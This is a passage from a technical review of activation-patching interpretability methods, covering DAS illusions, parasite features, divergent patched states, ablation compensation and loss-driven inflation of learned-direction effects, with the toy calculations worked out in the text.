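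They are right that an unread part is not by itself evidence against a direction, but a direction with an unread part can still pass the rescaled test. Suppose the source and base activations differ by d, and r is the part of d that the next matrix W reads. Patching along d adds all of d and changes W's output by Wd. Patching along r adds exactly r and changes the output by Wr, which equals Wd because W maps the rest of d to zero. A direction parallel to the difference between the two activations therefore passes the rescaled test, however much of that difference W erases. A faithful direction at an angle to the difference might still fail. But the learned MLP direction in GPT-2 lost about 70% of its effect with rescaling, so the toy calculation doesn't explain that loss.

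### A decrease of 46.7% or an accuracy of 4.2%

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 experiment found an effect that needs explaining. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name on 91.6% of the prompts, but patching the learned MLP direction changed the answer only 4.2% of the time. In their earlier work, DAS reached an IIA of around 85% on Alpaca, a language model solving a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those in training. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure in the MLP. On this interpretation, the DAS result was correct and would not have misled anyone who looked at the accuracy.

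They argue that the logit metric makes the effect look larger than it is. If a model gives "Mary" a probability of 50.5% and "John" 49.5%, a patch that changes these to 50.25% and 49.75% halves the logit difference, so the metric is 50% even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

Ratios do have this weakness, but it doesn't apply to the typical prompt in this experiment. At the average starting difference of 3.3, a 46.7% decrease lowers the odds of "Mary" over "John" from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component at one position, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. Three patches of that size could together change the answer even if none could alone.

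Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this argument. They repeated the DAS search and got similar accuracies, 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They then trained a direction in each layer-8 attention head separately. Each had an accuracy of about 0%, including those in heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal. Leaving either of these heads out of a search over all the heads reduced accuracy more than leaving out any other, yet a direction trained across just the two reached less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across many heads. If so, a component with an accuracy near zero may still contribute part of a signal.

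The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. Both find the name-position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and both think the layer-8 MLP carries little or none of it. They disagree about whether the learned MLP direction counts as a positive result. It does by the logit metric, in which case the method needs a further check, but it doesn't by accuracy, in which case the method's result already indicates that the MLP is the wrong place to look for the signal.

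Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could probably do that without representing anything about landmarks or cities. Wu and colleagues would train on many pairs and test on others. In the conference version, which Geiger co-wrote, Makelov and colleagues make a similar concession, suggesting that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. The objection matters less for the link to editing, where the aim is to change a single fact.

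Overfitting can't explain the name-position result in the same way, because that direction was tested on new names and a new template. A mixture of disconnected and dormant directions can generalise. In the three-neuron network, for example, the misleading patch works for every pair of numbers.

### What counts as the network's own variable

The groups also disagree about what makes one direction more genuine than another, and mathematics alone can't settle this. Makelov and colleagues point out that the roles in the three-neuron network depend on the choice of axes. Consider these three perpendicular directions:

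p = (1, 1, 0)/√2, q = (−1, 1, −2)/√6, r = (−1, 1, 1)/√3.

On these axes, p carries the input to the output, q varies but does not affect the output, and r is dormant. The third neuron is now a mixture of q and r, so the faithful and misleading directions have swapped, even though the network computes the same function as before.

Wu and colleagues use different axes, keeping the third neuron and replacing the first two with their sum and difference. The three coordinates then contribute x, −x and x to the output, so the network computes x − x + x. Replacing either positive copy with x′ changes the output to x′. They see the network as implementing the same simple algorithm in two ways, and note that causal abstraction doesn't determine which one is real.

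The layer-8 MLP's role can be reinterpreted in the same way. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal but normally cancel, in which case the patch reveals one by leaving the other unchanged. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights, strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and the same argument would imply that nearly every MLP along the route participates.

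They also rely on treating attention heads and MLPs as separate units, since earlier studies found that the two have different functions. The axes p, q and r are no less natural than the neurons in the toy network, but a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's hidden activation with the residual stream that bypasses it. Someone who considers these boundaries unimportant has much less reason to call the MLP direction illusory. The random-weight experiment is still evidence against the MLP having learned that direction.

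Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), including Potts, who co-wrote the reply, offer some common ground in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They study patches that create activations the network never produces by itself, and argue that whether such a patch is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In the three-neuron network, the misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), while an ordinary run on the number 5 produces (5, 0, 5). The difference has no effect on the output, so the patch is harmless if the researcher claims only that the output behaves as though the input were 5, but harmful if the claim is about which neuron carries the number.

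### Evidence beyond a successful patch

To decide a particular case, researchers need evidence about how the patch works as well as whether it works. The rescaled decomposition shows whether the effect depends on variation that has no influence on the next layer. It is most useful where a single matrix determines what later layers receive, as in an MLP. In the residual stream, researchers have to choose which later components to consider, and in the GPT-2 experiment they relied on prior knowledge of the name movers to select the 192 dimensions.

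That prior knowledge also let Makelov and colleagues check whether the components that normally write the signal also write along the learned direction, and whether the components that normally read the signal respond to that direction. For most tasks, nobody has traced the circuit in enough detail to do this. Another of their arguments compares how clearly the two groups of prompts separate along the read and unread parts of the direction. Wu and colleagues object that an activation can track a concept without affecting the output. But the illusion requires exactly this kind of activation in the unread part, and the evidence that the unread part produces the effect comes from patching, not from this comparison.

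Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because no copy of the signal at that position can bypass it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching results partly on this basis. It also chooses subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, rather than those with the largest effect on the output. This removes the direct incentive to join a disconnected direction to a dormant one. But patching in a bottleneck doesn't by itself rule out a misleading patch, since the one in the three-neuron network works even though the hidden layer is a complete bottleneck.

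Researchers can also check whether a patched activation resembles natural ones. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit with a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between two classes flipped one input's classification, but only through that unit. Moving the patched activation back among the natural activations for the target class removed the effect. They also added a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations toward natural ones with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without reducing IIA. They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when patched activations are closer to natural ones, and recommend testing the same patch in other contexts.

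Held-out pairs are still needed, especially for a direction trained on very few examples. The most convincing demonstration of the illusion would be a direction that changes the answer with high accuracy on held-out pairs, and neither GPT-2 experiment showed this. The MLP direction for name position generalised but rarely changed the answer, while the directions for facts changed answers only on the pairs used to train them. For this reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the dormant-pathway interpretation as disputed. Sutter and colleagues treat the illusion as a special case of a broader problem that does not require an unread or dormant direction.

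## Linear maps that join unrelated directions

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can join two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes in ordinary runs. A swap then changes the output as predicted, even though the network never connects the two directions. They call the result a parasite feature. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case.

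### One direction sorts inputs, another changes outputs

In an algorithm, some property of the input determines a variable's value, and that value affects the answer. A swap tests both links at once, so a map can pass by combining one direction that depends on the input property with a different direction that affects the answer.

The input side comes from a discriminative direction, along which every activation from one group of inputs lies above some threshold d and every activation from the other group lies below −d. The output side comes from a steering direction, along which the network gives one kind of output if the activation lies above a threshold t and another kind if it lies below −t. A steering direction need not correspond to any familiar concept. For example, Sutter and colleagues found some that add a constant to the network's answers to sums.

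The main example uses English verbs, which agree with the number of the subject ("the key is", "the keys are") but not with its gender. Suppose we add a neuron to a language model that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and that connects to nothing later in the model. The model's output stays the same on every input. Yet with a map that joins this neuron to the direction for verb number, swapping the neuron's value can turn "is" into "are". Real models often already have directions that separate inputs by gender, so the extra neuron isn't necessary.

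Sutter and colleagues concede that "unrelated" is hard to define, but they offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient. The two features should have no connection to each other in the training data, and moving along the discriminative direction should not shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

### The gender swap in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, a, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and the network doesn't use it to choose the verb. The second, b, sets the verb's number, which is singular when b is negative and plural when b is positive. Every prompt has a singular subject, so b is always −1. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (+1, −1).

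With the man as the base and the woman as the source, four patches give these results:

| Patched coordinate | Activation after the patch | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, −1) | Singular |
| b alone | (−1, −1) | Singular |
| The 45-degree direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | On the boundary |
| First coordinate of a linear map | (1, 1) | Plural |

The 45-degree direction raises b from −1 only to 0, and, as with dormant directions, no other angle does better.

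The linear map in the last row replaces (a, b) with (a, b − a). The base becomes (−1, 0) and the source becomes (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 0). Adding the first coordinate to the second then undoes the map and gives (1, 1), so gender now appears to control the verb.

For any invertible linear map, swapping the first coordinate produces

h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)] w,

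where r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. The vector r measures how the source differs from the base, and w is the direction in which the patch moves the activation. In a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector, so the patch can't be longer than the difference between source and base. Other linear maps only have to satisfy r·w = 1. Here r is (1, 0), which measures gender alone, and w is (1, 1), which changes number as well. The source and base differ by (2, 0), but the patch adds (2, 2).

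The reverse swap, from the man into the woman, gives (−1, −3), and the verb stays singular, as the made-up rule requires. A swap between two women changes nothing, so the verb is singular there too, although the rule requires a plural. No map can fix this, because the patch has no effect when the source and base are the same, and the model doesn't follow the rule in ordinary runs.

### When such a map exists

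Sutter and colleagues prove that this construction works in any number of dimensions under three assumptions:

1. Some direction steers the output.
2. Some direction, not parallel to the first, separates the two groups of inputs.
3. The activations within each group are close enough together along the separating direction.

The third assumption is about amplification. Let k be how far the patch moves the activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. A swap between groups has to carry every activation past the far threshold, while a swap within a group must not carry any activation across a threshold. Both hold if

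(m + t)/(2d) < k < g/e.

Here m is the largest distance of any ordinary activation from zero along the steering direction, g is the smallest distance from an ordinary activation to a steering threshold, and e is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction. The third assumption guarantees that the left side is smaller than the right, so a suitable k exists. In the toy network, k must exceed about one half, and it has no upper limit because all members of a group have the same value of a. The map above has k = 1.

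The network therefore counts as implementing an algorithm in which the first feature controls the second, provided it also gives the algorithm's answers in ordinary runs. The case of the two women shows that this condition is necessary, and the theorem for unrestricted maps includes it explicitly. A network that already solves the task meets the condition.

Rotations are less prone to this problem because they can't amplify. A second theorem covers them under stricter assumptions, which require d to exceed m + t and the groups to also be compact along the steering direction. If the toy network stored gender as −2 and +2, the 45-degree swap would take b from −1 to +1, and an ordinary rotation would be enough.

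These assumptions depend only on how the activations cluster and what happens when someone changes them, not on whether the network connects the two features. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature, and argue that a test that accepts every such pair of directions is too permissive. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a high score by itself, but it doesn't show how often the assumptions hold in real models.

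### Gender and verb number in trained models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, as in DAS, and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The swap replaces the first of these two coordinates. In the form they trained, this linear map stretches or shrinks the plane along two perpendicular axes, which adds three parameters to the rotation's millions.

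They tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model that handles both gender and number agreement correctly. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others, patching at the last token of the subject. They scored each swap by the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the original one. Rotations alone had some effect, and the more flexible maps had a stronger one, greatest at layer 4.

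Two other models allow a more exact comparison. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best rotation multiplied the odds by about 8 and the best more flexible map by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the two factors were nearly equal, at about 13 and 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium also picked out parasites. Since English has no such rule, it is hard to think of a faithful variable that would explain the effect.

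But a large change in the odds may not change which verb the model rates as more likely. If the odds were 100 to 1 in favor of the singular, multiplying the odds of the plural by 17 would still leave the singular ahead by about 6 to 1. The experiment shows that gender swaps can shift the odds in the chosen direction, but it gives less evidence about how often they would change which verb is more likely.

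A second invented rule shows that the effect extends beyond grammar and persists with new vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and then judged the sentiment, which depends on the adjectives. The map was trained to make the topic decide the label instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. After training on 600 pairs, Sutter and colleagues tested the map on 400 pairs built from nouns and adjectives it had not seen. Swapping the topic made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. Testing on new words therefore does not reveal the problem here, because the model represents new foods much like the old ones and the steering direction works for both.

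### The carry in two-digit addition

The parasite in the first experiment would mislead nobody, because no researcher would propose that gender controls verb number. The second experiment concerns a variable that researchers did propose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that models add two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, by adding the ones digits, recording whether to carry a one, and adding the carry to the tens.

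To test whether a model stores the carry as a separate variable, researchers can copy the carry value from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which has one. If the model does store it separately, the tens digit should drop by one, giving 81.

Ordinary DAS did poorly on this test. In Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted the patched answer 54% of the time on average across layers and 65% at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the model might have no carry variable or might store it nonlinearly, and expected beating these scores to require real progress.

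Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 others, patching at the last token. The maps were far more accurate than rotations, with the best result at layer 20. By the benchmark's measure, this looks like the progress that had been missing.

They then kept the layer and set-up the same but required swapping the carry to change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. For a change of 3, copying the absence of a carry into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No method of addition works like this, yet the trained map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each size of change.

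Like random labels for probes, this control tests whether the intervention method can succeed regardless of what the network computes. The maps fit the invented rules so well that success with the true rule is almost no evidence that the network uses this direction as its carry variable. Llama-3.1-8B may still have a carry variable in a form that the linear map missed, as Sutter and colleagues note.

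### Mapping the output across the plane

The extra linear map acts on only two coordinates, so researchers can draw the plane it uses. Sutter and colleagues moved a randomly chosen test prompt to each point in this plane and recorded how the output changed.

For the carry, the ordinary prompts formed two groups, with and without a carry, separated along one diagonal of the plane. Both groups lay in a region where the output stays unchanged. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when a prompt was moved far enough along the other diagonal.

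Simplified coordinates show how a swap in this layout converts a difference along one diagonal into movement along the other. Sums without a carry are at (−1, 1) and sums with a carry are at (1, −1). If the base has no carry and the source has one, copying the source's first coordinate moves the base to (1, 1), where the answer is 10 higher. With the roles reversed, the base moves from (1, −1) to (−1, −1), where the answer is 10 lower.

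The plane for the gender rule had the same layout. For comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b. At the best layer, swaps multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 74. The singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. A single direction could both separate the prompts and steer the verb, because moving a prompt toward the other group also moved it toward that group's output.

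This check is useful because it can distinguish a parasite from a faithful feature when both have high scores. But the comparison includes only one faithful case, the two directions of a parasite need not be perpendicular, and larger subspaces would be much harder to draw.

### Ablation as a test of necessity

A successful swap shows that a subspace is sufficient to change the output. Researchers can test whether it is necessary by ablating it, which means removing the part of the activation that lies in it and letting the network continue. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates subspaces in Llama-3.1 70B to test necessity and isolates them to test sufficiency.

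When Sutter and colleagues ablated the carry plane at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random planes at the same layer left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points over ten trials. The loss is slightly greater than for a typical random plane, but far smaller than it would be if the model needed the carry plane. If the model took its carries only from this plane, the ablation would make it carry in every sum or in none. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits add up to 10 or more, it would then get at most about 55% right if every pair were equally common.

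They could not run this test on the gender rule because the model doesn't follow that rule and so has no performance to lose.

Ablating a whole plane can also give the opposite wrong answer. In the toy network, it would disturb the verb by setting b to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. The parasite would then look necessary, although the network needs only its steering direction. Ablating only a would leave every verb unchanged and show that the network doesn't use gender. When the steering direction has a real function, removing only the direction that the map reads is therefore more informative.

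A small loss is not conclusive either, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because networks can compensate for missing parts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes one way this happens, which Rushing and Nanda discovered. Some neurons in late layers counteract an earlier attention head, and they do so less when researchers ablate the head. Part of the behavior therefore survives, and the ablation understates how much the head contributed.

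*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks this response in Pythia-410M while removing ten retrieval heads one at a time. As more heads are removed, the remaining retrieval heads contribute less and backup heads respond more strongly. By the tenth removal, the heads that normally suppress copying have almost stopped doing so.

A backup may also do nothing while the main components work, so ablating it alone makes it look irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main components, then ranks the others by how much more their ablation matters than before. In the name task that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small, this method recovers the backup heads documented in earlier work. Researchers could similarly test the carry plane by ablating it together with other places that might hold the carry. If accuracy still stayed near 99%, compensation would be a much less plausible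 explanation.

### A subspace that holds the model's answer

Even without a parasite, researchers can attach the wrong concept to a successful swap, because they may mislabel a subspace that does control the output. For example, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) applied DAS to three language models that judge whether arithmetic statements are correct. DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold arithmetic truth, because patching it could turn the models' wrong judgements into right ones.

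To check this interpretation, the study trained two probes on the subspace. On held-out samples, the probe for whether the statement was true performed at chance, while the probe for the model's upcoming answer was perfect. The subspace therefore held the model's prediction but no usable information about the truth.

A subspace that doesn't encode whether a statement is true can still correct mistakes, because when the only possible answers are "true" and "false", reversing a wrong answer always makes it right. Suppose a model wrongly rejects "7 + 5 = 12". Copying in the prediction "true" from any other statement corrects the error, even if that statement is "3 + 4 = 8", which the model wrongly accepted.

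A false statement that matches the model's wrong answer, such as "3 + 4 = 8", can separate the two interpretations. If the subspace encodes whether a statement is true, copying it from this one should push the model toward "false". If it encodes the model's prediction, the same swap should push the model toward "true". When a model is nearly always right, its predictions match the truth on almost every statement and neither swaps nor probes can distinguish the two, so researchers need to include plenty of the model's mistakes.

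The study also found that prompting the models to reason step by step corrected their answers by a route that bypassed the subspace, so the models could reach the right answer without the supposed truth variable.

### Patched states that no input produces

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent when it lies outside the range of activations that ordinary inputs of the intended class produce.

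Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose the activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes whose sides run parallel to the swapped axes.

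They measured divergence in practice with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points has to move to match another. They compared the distance between patched and ordinary activations with a baseline, the distance between two sets of ordinary activations. They tested three methods on Llama-based models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and DAS. In all three cases, the patched activations were farther from the ordinary ones than the baseline distance.

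Whether this matters depends on how later layers use the new combination. Suppose they use only the sign of one coordinate. A swap might pair a low positive value of that coordinate with a high value of another, which never happens naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign hasn't changed. Grant and colleagues consider such divergence harmless to claims about which directions affect the output.

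Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, such as the silent unit in their small circuit. That unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is zero for all four natural inputs. One input of class B has the activation (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit then rises to 0.5 while the circuit's other two units stay at zero, and the circuit reports class A.

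The same patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a separate context value can lead to a third answer, C. Context values below 1 do not normally produce C, but after the patch, any value between 0.75 and 1 does. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would see only the expected answer and miss the change.

### Training patches to stay close to ordinary states

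The penalty that Grant and colleagues add to DAS depends on the patched activation ĥ and on c, the average of ordinary activations with the intended values. It equals

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c),

which is smallest when the two vectors are close together and point the same way.

They tested a version restricted to the swapped subspaces on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. A small network sorted these activations into ten classes. Training the map on the network's outputs gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions and an IIA of 0.997. Training it on the penalty alone reduced the distance to 0.007 and gave an IIA of 0.9988. The penalty doesn't use the patched output, so in this setting staying close to the right ordinary states was enough to find the variables.

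Grant and colleagues also trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, and maps trained with the divergence penalty did better than maps trained on the output. Across 30 trained maps, the amount of divergence during training explained about 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. These settings are very simple, and the penalty discourages harmless divergence as much as the pernicious kind.

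### Why a parasite feature can look natural

A check for unnatural states works well against a dormant direction because any movement along that direction is unusual by definition. But a parasite's steering direction may vary often on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues point out that the patched activation can therefore be one the network often produces, though not from the inputs in the experiment.

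In the toy network, the misleading swap moves "The man next to the counter" from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). This is the same activation as for "The women next to the counter", whose subject is feminine and plural, so the patched state looks normal when researchers compare it with the states the network ordinarily produces. The reverse swap is easier to catch because it gives (−1, −3), and no sentence has a b of −3, but a researcher who examined only the swaps that changed the verb would miss it.

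Comparing patched states with the experiment's own prompts is a stricter test. All of those prompts have singular subjects, so (1, 1) would stand out. The carry feature would probably fail it too, because its swaps move sums into parts of the plane where no ordinary sum lies.

The penalty that Grant and colleagues propose depends on the choice of prompts in the same way. If the feminine prompts are all singular, their average activation is (1, −1), and the penalty moves the patched state back toward one that produces a singular verb. If half of them are plural, the average is (1, 0), and the distance term and the cosine are both the same for the misleading state (1, 1) as for the correct state (1, −1).

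## Comparing a learned patch with copying the whole state

Whether a patched activation looks natural depends on which prompts a researcher compares it with. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead compare the learned patch with copying the source's whole activation at the same site. Copying involves no fitting, so its result can't depend on how someone chose a map.

In published results, patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, even though the direction is only part of that activation. In GPT-2, patching the learned direction in the residual stream moved the model further toward the other name than copying the entire residual stream did. Tigges and colleagues reported a direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a scale where copying every activation in the layer scores exactly 100%. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of finding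 directions on 29 grammar tasks, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. The larger effect could come from the network or from the way DAS is trained.

### How the effects of the parts add up

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. The total effect, T, is the change in these log odds when the model reads the source input instead of the base input. Whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T at the readout (the last position after the last layer), or when it copies every position in a layer between inputs of the same length. At a single position in an earlier layer, its effect can be smaller or larger than T, so researchers have to measure it.

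Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which gives the rate at which they rise with each entry of the activation. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, adding a vector v to the activation changes the log odds by w·v. A patch along a unit direction d adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

(w·d)(d·Δ).

The patches along a complete set of perpendicular unit directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. Patching one direction therefore has a larger effect than copying everything exactly when the effects of the remaining directions sum to a negative number, meaning that the rest of the change moves the output back.

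Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The inputs differ only in the first entry, but the output responds to both.

| Patched part | Vector added to the base | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The extra effect of patching only the best direction comes from changing the second entry, which is the same in both inputs. Patching the perpendicular direction too would cancel that change.

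If w = (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the only entry that differs, so copying the whole activation has no effect on it. Yet patching along the 45-degree direction adds (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output by 0.5. That direction combines an unread direction with a dormant one, as Makelov and colleagues described.

For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

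and the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, this maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. In the three-neuron network that copies a number to its output, the angle is about 72 degrees and the ratio about 2.1. Copying the whole hidden activation from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but the best single direction gives about 9.3.

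A patch that has a larger effect than copying the whole state may still use the right direction, because the rest of the change can include a variable that works against the patched one. Suppose the inputs differ in two variables with opposite effects, so that the change in state is Δ = (1, 1) and the output weights are w = (2, −1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, while patching only the first variable has an effect of 2. The larger effect is correct for the first variable, because the patch leaves out the opposing effect of the second.

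In practice, researchers train one direction on many pairs and judge it by its average effect. This average can range from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of M, the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The average whole-state effect is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so a single direction may now fall short of it. For example, if one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1), every direction produces only half of the average whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such a shortfall in the name task when the prompts used twenty different names. No single direction they found reached T in any model, but DAS with 16 or more directions exceeded T every time.

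### Changing only the training loss

DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the source's answer after the patch. If the model gives that answer a probability of 80% in an ordinary run on the source input, a patch that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.22, while a patch that raises it to 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favors a patch that makes the answer more probable than it is in the ordinary run.

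A squared error, (effect − T)², penalises overshooting as much as falling short. To test whether the loss causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout with each loss, using the same random starting directions and the same data. They tested 1,168 combinations of model and task, using 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and names.

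With cross-entropy, the median effect of DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With squared error, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. A third loss, which compares the patched model's next-token probabilities with those of the source run, gave medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times T. Since copying the readout has an effect of exactly T, the excess under cross-entropy can't come from how the network uses the source's activation.

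The geometry also predicted how large the excess could become. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the change in the activation and the output's readout direction was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T. Across the 13 models whose logits have no built-in cap, the angle measured before training predicted the largest effect found with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

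Cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where the search had found some direction that did. Of the 28 exceptions, 27 came from tasks built around words such as "ever", which normally need a negative word earlier in the sentence. In those cases the base answer was always "ever", and the models already gave it a probability of well under 1%. Lowering its logit further would have increased the log odds but hardly changed the cross-entropy.

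In the tasks where they checked, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a second variable working against the first, as in the example above, doesn't explain the excess. In CausalGym's verb agreement tasks, the two subjects can differ in noun as well as number, like "senators" and "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

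Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the excess either. On sentence templates kept out of training, DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases of the name task with two names. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, but mainly because no direction exceeded T on those sentences any more. Larger models had more room for inflation. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the maximum effect grew by 24% to 41% relative to T, and the effect of DAS by 16% to 29%.

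The squared error corrects the size of the effect but doesn't guarantee that the learned direction is the variable's own. The effect changes continuously as the direction turns, so in a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions have an effect of exactly T.

### Sites with a learned effect but no whole-state effect

At the readout, every effect on the answer passes through the patched activation. Researchers usually want to locate a variable earlier in the network, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched single positions at every second layer of six models with up to about a billion parameters. Across 460 combinations of model and task, the change in the input reached 18,221 sites. At 16,489 of them, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation.

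Copying one position might understate what the network does there, because some positions may matter only in combination. Each site was therefore also copied together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, to measure how much the site added. The effect of DAS was significantly higher than the larger of the two whole-state effects at 15,998 sites. Depending on the model and the method of summing, 51% to 64% of the total DAS effect was in excess of that larger whole-state effect.

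At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the answer although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04 T), but one in ten was larger than 0.43 T. The confidence intervals for the whole-state effects had a median upper limit of only 0.001 T, so weak statistics don't explain the lack of significant positive effects.

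For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and a version with "vile" and "hated", and had to choose between "great" and "terrible". Copying the whole layer 10 activation at the verb from one prompt into the other moved the answer by about 0.1 T, while copying only its component along the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. In the one training run that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined more closely, nearly all of the DAS effect came from copying negative reviews into positive ones. Copying positive reviews into negative ones had an effect of only 0.03 T, which would be strange if the direction simply represented sentiment.

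The result also depends on the target of the loss. Directions trained with a squared error toward T typically had a larger effect than copying the whole state, because a single position usually carries only part of T. Directions trained toward the whole-state effect at their own site came close to matching it. But this training requires measuring the whole-state effect first, so the match gives no new evidence about the site.

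Tanyel and Ayvaz also made a more informative comparison, using two directions that require no training. One was the average difference between the two classes of activation, and the other was the average gradient of the output. Patching along either one gave about 0.9 times the whole-state effect, summed over the sites outside the name tasks. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. The excess over the whole-state effect thus comes from patching a particular mixture of directions, and training on cross-entropy is one way to find such a mixture.

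### Effects that run through attention

An attention head scores each earlier position and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much it copies from each position. If a is the gradient of a position's score, copying the whole activation changes the score by a·Δ to first order. Patching along d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ). This has the same form as before, so a learned direction can raise the score by up to ½‖a‖‖Δ‖ even if a·Δ is zero.

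Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, a large enough rise in a score can make the head copy heavily from a position to which it previously gave almost no weight. For example, raising a weight from 1% to 50% takes an increase of about 4.6 in the score.

To measure how much this contributes, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run. Freezing them removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching, and 75% of DAS's effect at the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no effect. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. In the movie review, freezing attention reduced the learned patch's effect at the verb from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, about the same as the whole-state effect.

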